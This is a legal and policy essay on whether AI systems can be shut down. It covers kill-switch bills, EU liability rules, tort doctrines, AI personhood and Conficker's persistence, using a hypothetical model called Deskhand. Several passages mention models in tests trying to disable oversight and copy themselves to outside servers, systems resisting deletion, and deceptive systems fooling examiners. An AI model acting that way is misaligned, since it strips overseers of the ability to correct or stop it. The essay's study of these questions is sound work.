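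Two other Senate proposals that month would have applied earlier in a system's life. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators were drafting a bill to let the federal government block unsafe models. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Neither measure would depend on recalling copies, and neither do the companies' own promises to withhold risky models.

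Senators from both parties told the Associated Press in September that they did not expect any AI bill to advance soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acted until it had a "holy heck moment".

### Britain's proposed last-resort power

A proposal by British MPs targets data centres instead of AI developers. In Sobel (2026), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from several parties proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential networks. The amendment would allow regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency.

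The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network or information system, and that the compromise had created a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could involve large-scale disruption to essential services, a serious weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The harm would not need to have happened yet.

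Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, maintain a secure channel for the minister's orders, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before resuming operations. If an operator disobeyed, officials could close its premises or turn off its systems themselves. The operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. The American bill doesn't require emergency exercises or set these conditions for restarting.

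Stopping a model at the data centre can work even when its developer has lost control of it. If a company in Leeds offered a downloaded copy of Deskhand to thousands of British customers from a British data centre, the minister could have the data centre stop it without involving Northgate. However, the amendment covers only AI systems "made available" to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. It would therefore miss a stolen copy that a criminal ran privately on rented British servers and used to attack a hospital, because the criminal would not have made it available to anyone. The amendment would also have no effect on a copy in a foreign data centre or on a home computer.

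Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords. He called the new powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He also proposed an amendment, published by the UK Parliament, that would let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, make a provider suspend a frontier system that failed its safety standards. The institute could act when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to essential networks, without waiting for an incident.

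The British government opposed the kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking access there would not stop people developing or misusing models elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States. These objections are convincing for models hosted abroad, but they do not show that a kill switch would be useless against a system attacking British networks from a British data centre.

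Meanwhile, the government was proposing its own power, which could stop some AI systems without their developers' help. An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister, on national security grounds, direct certain organisations, including providers of essential services, to remove or disable a supplier's products. The minister could therefore order a hospital to delete its copy of a model even if the developer was abroad or had gone out of business. The power would work only on users the government can identify, though their systems are also the ones it most needs to protect.

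On October 19 the UK government added a further amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, as Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a government clause from the same month would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

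### The case for and against mandatory switches

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier 2026), Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen object that lawmakers have left unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The American bill does identify who decides, but its trigger is much less clear, because a loss-of-control scenario includes any pursuit of an unintended goal. If a shop's AI purchasing agent ignored an instruction to buy one brand because another was cheaper, that might literally qualify. DHS would be very unlikely to shut down a model over this, but the provider might have to report thousands of such cases, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

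Perez argues that the term "kill switch" makes a legal and institutional problem look like an engineering one. He gives the example of a man who became trapped in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Stopping an escalator without cause can also injure people. A law that requires a switch therefore has to make someone responsible for using it and cover cases where that person makes the wrong decision.

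The American bill does less than the British amendment for those harmed by a mistaken stop. A company must obey while it appeals, and the bill provides no compensation for the company or the customers who depend on its system. DHS must consider backups and critical infrastructure when it writes its rule, but the section on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. But closing a whole data centre under the British power could also stop unrelated services running there.

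A mandatory switch could become a target. The Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that such a switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and that regulators should instead require rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. For a hosted model the added danger is probably modest, since the provider can already turn off its own servers and an attacker who took over its controls could do the same. But a government channel for shutdown orders would give attackers another target, because a forged order could stop a service that hospitals or banks use. The danger would be greater if developers built remote switches into the copies they supplied to customers, since anyone who obtained the controls could turn off every copy at once.

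Supporters reply that companies currently have no legal duty to keep a working off switch, even as AI systems begin to move money and control equipment. Lieu also wants the government to have a clear procedure to use instead of the export law that it "awkwardly" used against Anthropic. This is the strongest argument for the bill, because the bill would supply the missing authority in a case where the provider can already stop the system. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the switch to a car's brakes and says that customers will trust companies that can stop their agents. If he is right, companies have some reason to provide a reliable switch without a law.

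The sponsors cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but popular support doesn't show that a law could guarantee one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supports the bill partly because models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The bill might help a company stop such a model before it escaped. But once a copy was running on a server that no covered entity controlled, DHS would face the same problem as with the copy stolen from Northgate.

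## Liability and personhood arguments that assume continuing control

A shutdown order addressed to Northgate would not help someone injured by a stolen copy of Deskhand, but that person might still sue the company. A court can in principle award damages for harm from a system that nobody can switch off, because liability law covers who pays for harm rather than who must stop it. In practice, judges and legislators often decide who should pay by asking who controlled the risk. Before release, a developer controls how it designs and tests a model, and whether anyone else gets the weights. After release, the developer may be unable to correct, recall or stop the copies. A liability rule relies on the shutdown premise only if it depends on control after release.

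### The EU's definition of control

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, gives an unusually explicit definition of control after release. It treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive.

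In *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024), the German legal scholar Gerhard Wagner sums up the principle behind the new law as "liability follows control". The 1985 rules judged a product by its condition on the day it went on sale, because the manufacturer could do little about it afterwards. Wagner argues that this is no longer true, because manufacturers can now use wireless updates to change the safety of products that customers already own.

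Article 4 of the Directive treats a manufacturer as having control if it adds a component or modifies the product, or agrees to someone else doing so. Having "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through a third party, is also enough.

Control matters mainly because it removes a defence. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, such as its software, a connected digital service, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

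Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A breach of privacy is not enough, so the customers whose addresses Deskhand disclosed would have to rely on other laws. But if a caller to the gas supplier's emergency line said she smelled gas, Deskhand told her to relight her boiler, and an explosion injured her, she could claim against Northgate as the software's manufacturer.

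Northgate might get little help from the later-defect defence, because a model's weights do not change by themselves. If a certain phrase makes Deskhand ignore its safety instructions, that phrase would have worked on the day of release, even if nobody discovered it for a year. Northgate would need a different defence, which applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Control makes that defence harder to use too, because the defect must have been undiscoverable for as long as the product was within the manufacturer's control.

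### An update that nobody has to install

A developer that has published its model's weights can post a corrected version but cannot make anyone download it. Under the literal wording of Article 4, this still counts as control, because the definition requires an ability to supply updates and does not mention installing them. On this reading, a developer could remain in control of a model for as long as it could publish updates.

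The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, point to a narrower result. Recital 51 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) excludes liability for a missing security update where "supply or installation" is beyond the manufacturer's control, giving the example of an owner who does not install an update the manufacturer has supplied. Together, the two provisions suggest the following results for a fault that arises after release.

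| Copy of Deskhand | Who decides whether an update takes effect | Northgate's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| On Northgate's servers | Northgate | It loses the later-defect defence |
| On the bank's servers | The bank | It loses the defence if it supplies no fix, but probably keeps it if the bank ignores one |
| Downloaded from a public page | Whoever downloaded it | The same as for the bank's copy, if the Directive applies at all |
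| Stolen before Deskhand went on the market | The thief | It is not liable, because it never placed the product on the market |

An optional update therefore counts as control only in a limited sense, because Northgate is responsible for offering a fix but not for people who refuse it. This rule is sensible, since a developer can always publish a correction, but it assumes much less control than the shutdown premise does.

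Recital 51 also states that the Directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. Wagner calls this sentence a mystery, because a manufacturer that must pay damages for a missing update in effect has a duty to supply it. He acknowledges that a consumer could not use the Directive to demand the update. The Directive also omits most of the duties to monitor products after sale that exist in product safety law. It does not require recalls, and only requires courts to take a recall into account when they decide whether a product was defective.

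Northgate fares worse if the fault was there at release. If the company publishes a fix and the gas supplier ignores it, the injured caller can apparently still claim the full amount from Northgate, because under Article 13 a third party's failure to act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A court could reduce her compensation only if she, or someone she was responsible for, had been at fault. Her right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. Until then, Northgate could owe damages for copies it cannot find, let alone stop, because liability under this part of the Directive does not depend on being able to shut them down.

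### The exclusion for open-source software

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". Under its recitals, putting such software on an open repository does not count as placing it on the market unless the developer does so commercially. If a manufacturer then builds the software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the software.

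The exclusion depends on whether the software is supplied commercially, not on whether the supplier can still control it. A university that publishes a model for research would escape liability, and so would a volunteer. A company that publishes weights for free to attract customers to its paid service probably would not, because the Directive counts free supply as commercial when it forms part of a business. A model whose licence banned commercial use would also seem to fall outside the exclusion, because Recital 14 describes open-source licences as letting anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. The American AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would exempt companies that provide a system only for non-commercial use.

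Developers of open-weight models might also argue that a file of weights is not a product. The Directive's recitals exclude information, including "the mere source code of software", but list AI systems among the kinds of software it covers. Weights fall somewhere between the two, so the courts will have to decide.

The exclusion works well when a business stands between the developer and the victim, because the business can stop using the model and can pay compensation. It works badly when a criminal downloads a university's model and injures someone with it, because the victim would have a claim against the criminal under ordinary law but probably none against anyone under the Directive. Article 8 allows but does not require member states to compensate victims from special schemes when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

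### Negligence in American law

The United States has no equivalent of the Directive, and its courts have been reluctant to treat software sold on its own as a product, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains. Someone harmed by a hosted chatbot may therefore have to sue for negligence. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, explains that the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. She cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's point that negligence covers only harm the defendant could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

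The word "prevented" could refer to control before release or after it. If Northgate published Deskhand without testing whether it gave dangerous advice about gas, it could have prevented the harm by testing the model or withholding the weights. A court can find it negligent on that basis even if nobody can recall a single copy. But if the claim is that Northgate should have stopped Deskhand after the first explosion, the victim must show that it could have done so, which requires the shutdown premise or at least the ability to stop the copy that injured her.

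In an article on AI products, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a ruling under Florida law that relies on control before release. The court held that a duty of care requires the defendant to have created a foreseeable risk and to be "in a position to control that risk". The allegation that the defendants knew of their product's dangers and released it anyway was enough, at that early stage of the case, to establish a duty to reduce the risk or ensure sufficient precautions to protect others from it. A developer that publishes a model's weights knowing they are dangerous could owe the same duty, since it controlled the risk until it published them.

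Such a developer would probably argue that whoever misused the model caused the harm. That argument is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, and a public record of earlier incidents makes misuse more foreseeable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company using an agent cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent behaved unpredictably, since unpredictability is part of the risk the company knew about. In their view, a responsible director could not approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. This argument uses ordinary negligence law to require an off switch, but only for the company's own agent.

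Courts have yet to settle how far these duties go. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, claiming that the company had knowingly developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the claim succeeds, it will help define reasonable care for systems that a developer still controls, but it may do less to define it for copies outside the developer's control.

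Some negligence arguments assume that a human supervisor can stop the system. Companies often assign an employee to supervise an AI system, and when it causes harm, the developer can blame the employee for not intervening. Tschider objects that these supervisors usually don't know how the system can fail, so they can't intervene knowledgeably. If a night operator at the gas supplier had a working stop button but no reason to think Deskhand's advice was wrong, the button would help Northgate in court more than it would protect callers.

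Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. In product cases, this doctrine lets a court infer a defect from how a product failed, without proof of exactly what went wrong. It could help people harmed by copied models, who may have no access to the developer's records or to the machine that ran the copy. The doctrine could apply even if no one had been able to stop the model.

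### Warning people and recalling products

American courts also recognise some duties that begin after a sale. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law published in 1998, covers warnings in section 10 and recalls in section 11. Both sections apply to sellers and distributors of products, so a court would first have to accept that an AI model is a product.

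Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn customers after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. Four conditions must hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume they don't know about the danger.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

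*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, shows how these conditions work. In 2006, Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was seriously injured. Three years earlier, the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron knew whom to warn, because it had sold the car to an authorised dealer that regularly asked it for replacement safety stickers. The judge allowed the claim to go to trial.

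Northgate is in the same position with the bank, whose address it has, but it has no list of the people who downloaded Deskhand from a public page. It could post a notice there, and an honest user who read it could delete the file, but a criminal would ignore it. Section 10 requires customers to be able to protect themselves once they know of the danger, and doesn't require the seller to be able to stop anything. The duty becomes weaker as copies spread to people the seller cannot identify.

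The duty to recall is much narrower. Section 11 makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically required the recall or the seller chose to begin one. Even then, the seller is liable only if it failed to act reasonably. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device manufacturers, dismisses any wider duty as "garbage". The blog is partisan, but it lists decisions from the highest courts of New York, Illinois, Kansas, Kentucky and several other states, and dozens of federal rulings, nearly all of which reject a general duty to recall.

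The courts reasoned that if every safety improvement created a duty to recall older versions, manufacturers would face costs that nobody could calculate. The Kansas Supreme Court thought that legislators and agencies were better placed to weigh the costs and benefits of "locating, recalling, and retrofitting products". Long before anyone published a model's weights, American judges had refused to assume that recall was easy.

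Section 11 applies only if some agency can order a recall. Agencies can order recalls of cars and medical devices, but no American agency has a clear general power to recall an AI model. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, an order under it might count as the government directive that section 11 requires. A developer that responded carelessly could owe damages to victims as well as fines to the government. But a developer that had taken every reasonable step would not be liable just because copies survived.

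The rule on voluntary recalls could discourage developers from attempting them. If Northgate announced a recall of Deskhand and carried it out badly, it could be liable under section 11, whereas a company that had never started one would not be. Because a recall of published weights is almost certain to be incomplete, Northgate's lawyers might advise it to call its request to users a safety notice rather than a recall.

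### Legal doctrines that expect escape

Some older rules assume that a dangerous thing may escape its keeper. The best known comes from the English case of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to seal some old mine shafts beneath it. Water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the courts held him liable. In the lower court, Mr Justice Blackburn said that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril".

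This principle suits uncontrollable software in one respect. The keeper is liable for what escapes whether or not he could have got it back, so he has a reason to think carefully before he collects the dangerous thing. But the rule itself fits AI poorly, at least in England, because it protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury. It would not apply to a drained bank account or an injured caller.

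The English rule also fails to cover the two most likely ways for weights to get out. If thieves took Deskhand, Northgate could rely on *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), in which the occupier of a building was not liable after an unknown person deliberately blocked a sink and left the tap running. If Northgate published the weights itself, a court might well decide that a deliberate release is not an escape. Victims would then have to show negligence.

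The American version of the rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and is not limited to land. It applies to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Running an ordinary chatbot would not meet that test, but developing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might.

Water and software also escape differently. When Rylands's reservoir burst, he lost the water, and it could flood the mine only once. A thief who copies Deskhand leaves Northgate's copy untouched, and the stolen copy can produce any number of others. A strict rule could therefore make a developer liable for harm with no natural limit, possibly more than it could ever pay for. The rules proposed for such systems need to address how liability works when a developer can neither stop the harm nor pay the damages.

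The law on dangerous animals is a closer match. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, however carefully he kept it. Anyone who owns or possesses the animal is a keeper, so the owner of a stolen tiger remains liable along with the thief. If an animal escapes and nobody owns or possesses it any longer, its last keeper remains the keeper until someone else becomes its keeper.

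Applied to software, this last provision would cover a copy of Deskhand that was spreading across hijacked computers whose owners did not know it was there. Northgate would remain responsible even though it had lost all control. No court has applied the Act to software, and its wording rules that out, but a legislator could copy the principle. The number of copies would again be a difficulty. A tiger is in one place, so its keeper's liability for new damage ends when someone catches or shoots it, whereas catching one copy of a program leaves the others running.

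In American law, under the second Restatement of Torts, the keeper of a wild animal native to the area stopped being strictly liable once the animal had escaped and returned to its natural state. Copying this exception for software would be dangerous because it would release a developer from liability once its model had spread too widely for anyone to recover.

### Authority that outlasts dismissal

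The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with incomplete revocation. An employer can dismiss an agent instantly, but customers may not hear about it for months. In the English case of *Summers v Solomon* (1857), a man employed his nephew to run a jewellery shop and regularly paid for the stock the nephew ordered. After leaving the job, the nephew ordered more jewellery in his uncle's name and disappeared with it. The uncle had to pay because he had never told the supplier that his nephew had left.

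The nephew had what lawyers call apparent authority, which depends on what the employer has led other people to believe, not on what he has privately told the agent. The American Restatement (Third) of Agency states that dismissing an agent does not by itself end this authority. It lasts until the other person can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission to act for the employer.

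This doctrine fits some AI agents well. Suppose the furniture shop cancels its Deskhand agent but forgets a second installation, which still has access to the shop's email account and promises a customer a refund. The law doesn't treat software as an agent in the full sense, but a court could reach the same result by treating it as the shop's tool. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The furniture shop would probably have to honour the refund.

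The shop's liability doesn't depend on whether it can stop the program. It can protect itself by telling customers that the agent no longer acts for it, just as the uncle could have written to the supplier. Blycha and colleagues propose a more systematic version, an official register that lists each agent with the person or company responsible for it. Revoking an agent's registered authority would be a "legal kill switch". The program might keep running, but anyone who checked the register would know not to deal with it.

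However, apparent authority has narrow limits. It must come from something the shop did, so a stranger's copy of Deskhand that claimed to represent the shop would not bind it. It also mostly concerns contracts and statements that people rely on. It would not help the victim if a copy broke into a hospital's network, because the copy would not be claiming anyone's authority.

### Whether rights for AI would endanger the off switch

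So far, these rules have treated an AI system as a thing or a tool. If the law recognised some systems as persons, switching them off could raise the question of their own rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names four public figures who have recently warned against this: the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. Their concern can be set out in five steps.

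1. A state recognises some AI systems as persons with fundamental rights.
2. These include a right to continued existence, similar to the human right to life.
3. Switching off such a system violates that right.
4. The law would therefore prevent or delay a shutdown, even if the system became dangerous.
5. People would be less safe than if AI systems had no rights.

The conclusion that giving an AI system rights would make people less safe assumes that someone could otherwise stop the system. This is a serious concern for a hosted model, because its provider can stop it in minutes and legal rights might be the only obstacle. When thousands of people have downloaded a model, the main obstacle is reaching the copies, which would be just as difficult if the model had no rights.

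Alexander and Simon accept the first two steps for the sake of argument, though they don't think current systems qualify as persons. They reject the third. Turning off an AI system while preserving its weights and current state is reversible, so in their view it restricts the system's liberty without ending its existence. American law already allows the state to restrict human liberty to protect the public if it follows fair procedures, as with quarantine or the involuntary commitment of dangerous patients. Deleting the system would be much harder to justify.

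They also describe how the procedure might work. A trusted monitoring AI without legal personhood would suspend a system as soon as it showed defined signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, with a representative speaking for the suspended system. Further reviews would follow at set intervals, and the government would have to justify each extension, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion. This is a good answer to the fourth step, because the review comes after the suspension and so due process would not delay an emergency shutdown.

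The second part of the argument concerns whether a system would cooperate. Alexander and Simon point out that safety researchers worry less about legal permission for an off switch than about whether a capable system would accept one. A system that expected deletion would have a reason to resist. If the law credibly guaranteed that it would be turned on again, accepting suspension might be better for it than resisting. This is plausible in theory, but it assumes that the system understands the guarantee, believes it and cares about continuing to exist.

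The reply depends on the shutdown premise even more than the warning does. To suspend an AI person, the authorities must find it, stop it everywhere and preserve its state. If they suspend one copy of Deskhand while a thousand others keep running, they have not protected the public, and it is unclear whether they have detained anyone. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as one individual when a single model runs as vast numbers of brief, overlapping conversations. They suggest that identity would be easier to establish for a robot that runs entirely on its own hardware and that nobody can back up. Such a robot would exist in one place and be about as easy to detain as a human.

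Preserving a dangerous system also makes a permanent shutdown harder to guarantee, because whoever stores the system must keep it from thieves, careless staff and any later owner who wants to run it again. Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of its released models as evidence that suspension is affordable, but their argument also requires saving the system's current state, which that commitment does not cover. A right to continued existence could also conflict with model deletion orders, in which a court or regulator requires a company to destroy a model built from unlawfully obtained data.

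Alexander and Simon would limit personhood to systems with, among other things, a robust inclination to act morally. A system that nobody could align would probably not qualify, so no rights would protect it. A system that qualifies and later turns out to be dangerous, or that qualifies by deceiving its examiners, is a harder case. Their procedure allows for later danger by having AI persons report their own dangerous tendencies, but a deceptive system would have no reason to comply. Safety would then depend on the monitoring AI and on a switch that worked without the system's consent.

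Several American states have passed or proposed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, according to Alexander and Simon. These laws keep rights from blocking a shutdown, but they don't give anyone the means to carry one out.

### Companies run by algorithms

A company is also a legal person, and the state that creates it can dissolve it. Alexander and Simon describe dissolution as the corporate equivalent of a kill switch, so they consider the off-switch problem already solved for AI systems that have only corporate personhood. Other scholars, including Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, favour this kind of personhood as a way for people and AI systems to bargain.

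The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might already allow software to control a company with no human owners. Someone would set up a limited liability company, adopt an operating agreement requiring it to follow a program's decisions, transfer money to it, and then resign as its only member. Statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern thought a well-drafted agreement could avoid this. The lawyer Matthew Scherer has disputed his reading of the statutes, and a court might well refuse to accept a company with no members. The founder could get a similar result more safely by keeping a human member who always did what the program decided.

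Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, developed the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that companies controlled by algorithms would have their greatest advantage in crime and terrorism because prison does not deter them. A company would give the program a legal identity, letting it trade and own property without revealing that no human was in charge. American states often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones to dissolve. A company can also move its registration to another state or country, and governments that compete for registration fees have little reason to turn it away.

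LoPucki's argument undermines the claim that dissolution works as an off switch. Suppose a program runs a company called Larkfield Trading from a rented server abroad and uses it to sell stolen data. A court in Delaware, where Larkfield is registered, dissolves the company. Larkfield can no longer carry on business in its own name, and its bank should close the account. But the program still has everything it needs to run. It can continue without a company if it can pay for the server in cryptocurrency, or it can pay someone to register another company.

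Alexander and Simon ask whether an AI system's rights would prevent a shutdown, and their answer about companies is correct. No company has a right to exist that could prevent the state from dissolving it. But a dissolution order would end only the legal person. To stop the program, someone would have to find the server and persuade or compel its owner to turn it off, then do the same for every other copy.

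## How long worms and botnets have lasted

In 2014, nearly a million computers still carried the Conficker worm, five years after defenders had cut it off from its authors, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Free removal tools existed, and the worm's authors had long since abandoned it. Worms and botnets mainly test reach and permanence, because nearly everyone agreed that the programs should be removed, and defenders could often see roughly where they were.

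### How a sinkhole counts infections

A machine in a botnet regularly contacts an internet address to get instructions. If defenders gain control of that address, they can direct the traffic to a server of their own, called a *sinkhole*. The sinkhole cuts the machine off from the botnet's operator and logs the contact, but it normally does not remove the infection. Shadowserver, a non-profit that runs many sinkholes, helps police and national cybersecurity teams warn the owners of infected machines.

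The logs list internet addresses, which are an unreliable way to count computers because many internet providers regularly give their customers new ones. At the time of the Conficker study, Dutch customers could keep an address for months, but German customers typically got a new one every 24 hours, so a single German machine could appear as seven in a weekly count. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) describes one infected machine that contacted a sinkhole from changing addresses over two months.

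Counting addresses can also miss infections. All the computers in an office may share one address, and so may many customers of the same provider, which is why Asghari and colleagues left India out of their analysis. A computer that is switched off, or behind a firewall that blocks the traffic, isn't counted. China's count fell sharply in late 2010, but the researchers suspect that many machines had moved to a newer kind of address that the sinkhole could not detect.

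These errors can be large. In six weeks at the end of 2014, the Conficker sinkhole logged 12 million addresses, roughly twelve times the estimated number of infected machines. To compare countries, Asghari and his co-authors used the average number of different addresses per hour. Few machines change address within an hour, so this method rarely counts a machine twice, but it misses every machine that is off at the time. An hourly count therefore understates the size of a botnet, but it can still show how fast the botnet is shrinking if it is always too low by about the same proportion.

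### Conficker and the group that fought it

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had already released a fix. Two months later, about a third of computers still didn't have the fix. Trend Micro, a security company, says the highest estimates put Conficker on 9 million machines.

In late January 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that run the internet's domain names formed the Conficker Working Group. Machines infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions at 250 new domain names every day. The group had to register or block all of them, because the worm's creators needed only one to control the machines. It mostly succeeded, but two small mistakes in March let the creators update some of the machines to a version that generated 50,000 names a day. In April they used the botnet to install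 a fake antivirus program, which nearly a million people paid for. In 2011 police arrested several people connected with the scheme.

According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group considered its biggest success to be keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet. Its biggest failure was that it could not clean the infected computers. The group had stopped anyone from sending Conficker new instructions, but the existing copies kept running their old ones, which included spreading.

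### Six years of clean-up

Asghari and colleagues studied the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 and compared 62 countries. Conficker suited this comparison unusually well because its creators had lost control of it and every relevant fix was available by early 2009. Any decline in infections therefore came mostly from people cleaning, updating or replacing their machines.

Conficker kept spreading for a long time without its authors. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the working group formed, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. At the peak, the number of infections ranged from 0.01 percent to over 1 percent of broadband subscribers, depending on the country. After that, infections in each country fell by a roughly constant percentage every week.

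Anything that shrinks by a constant percentage has a fixed *half-life*, the time it takes to fall by half. If γ is the weekly decay rate, the number of infections left after t weeks is

N(t) = N(0) × e^(−γt)

and the half-life is ln 2 / γ, or about 0.693 / γ. The median country had a decay rate of 0.009, which gives a half-life of 77 weeks, or about a year and a half. The table applies the study's range of rates to a country that starts with a million infected machines.

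| Speed of clean-up | Fall per year | Half-life | Machines left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (γ = 0.005) | 23% | 2 years 8 months | About 74,000 |
| Median (γ = 0.009) | 37% | 1 year 6 months | About 9,300 |
| Fast (γ = 0.0133) | 50% | 1 year | About 1,000 |

At the median rate, the number of infected machines would take about thirty years to fall from a million to one. The formula is of little use for predicting when the last copies will disappear, because a few hard-to-reach machines don't follow an average. Over time, the worldwide total should also fall more slowly than the median country's, because countries with slow clean-up account for a growing share of the remaining infections.

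Later counts roughly fit the curve. At the median rate, a million machines in September 2014 would have fallen to about 630,000 a year later. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* gives the working group's estimate as over 600,000 addresses, and DomainTools reported over 700,000 at about the same time. Both figures count addresses rather than machines, so the comparison is loose.

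*After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*, an article from about 2020, reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender was still registering up to 150,000 Conficker detections a month, mostly in Brazil, India, Thailand and the Philippines. The worm was therefore still active after 12 years. A detection means that antivirus software noticed the worm, and one infected machine can trigger many detections, so the figure doesn't show how many machines carried it.

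### Why clean-up programmes made no visible difference

Several countries set up national programmes to identify infected computers, warn their owners through internet providers and help them remove the infection. Germany's programme offered free tools and a call centre. Asghari and his co-authors expected Conficker to disappear faster in these countries, but found no sign that it did. If the programmes had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in decay rates at least as large as the one they found about 54 percent of the time.

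Only a handful of countries had such programmes, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Germany also did much of its work against Conficker before its centre opened in 2010. Still, no programme stood out, and one that doubled the speed of clean-up probably would have.

The internet providers may not have passed on the warnings. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said that providers received the Conficker data, but providers had little reason to spend money dealing with a botnet that no longer had an operator. This was short-sighted, because the same neglected machines also caught other infections. About 15 percent of the addresses in the logs of GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs, although the overlap was only 6 percent when researchers compared the logs day by day.

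Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Both providers still had relatively low infection peaks. Finland, which had been notifying owners since 2005, also had consistently low infection rates, so long-running efforts may help more than the comparison of national programmes suggests.

A country's level of software piracy and its general level of computer development were the strongest predictors of how high Conficker infections peaked there. Other things being equal, the peak was about five and a half times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their software. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of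 Windows it infected. The computers still infected belonged disproportionately to people who were slow to replace them, and who were probably the hardest to reach with a warning.

### Infections that wait for a new operator

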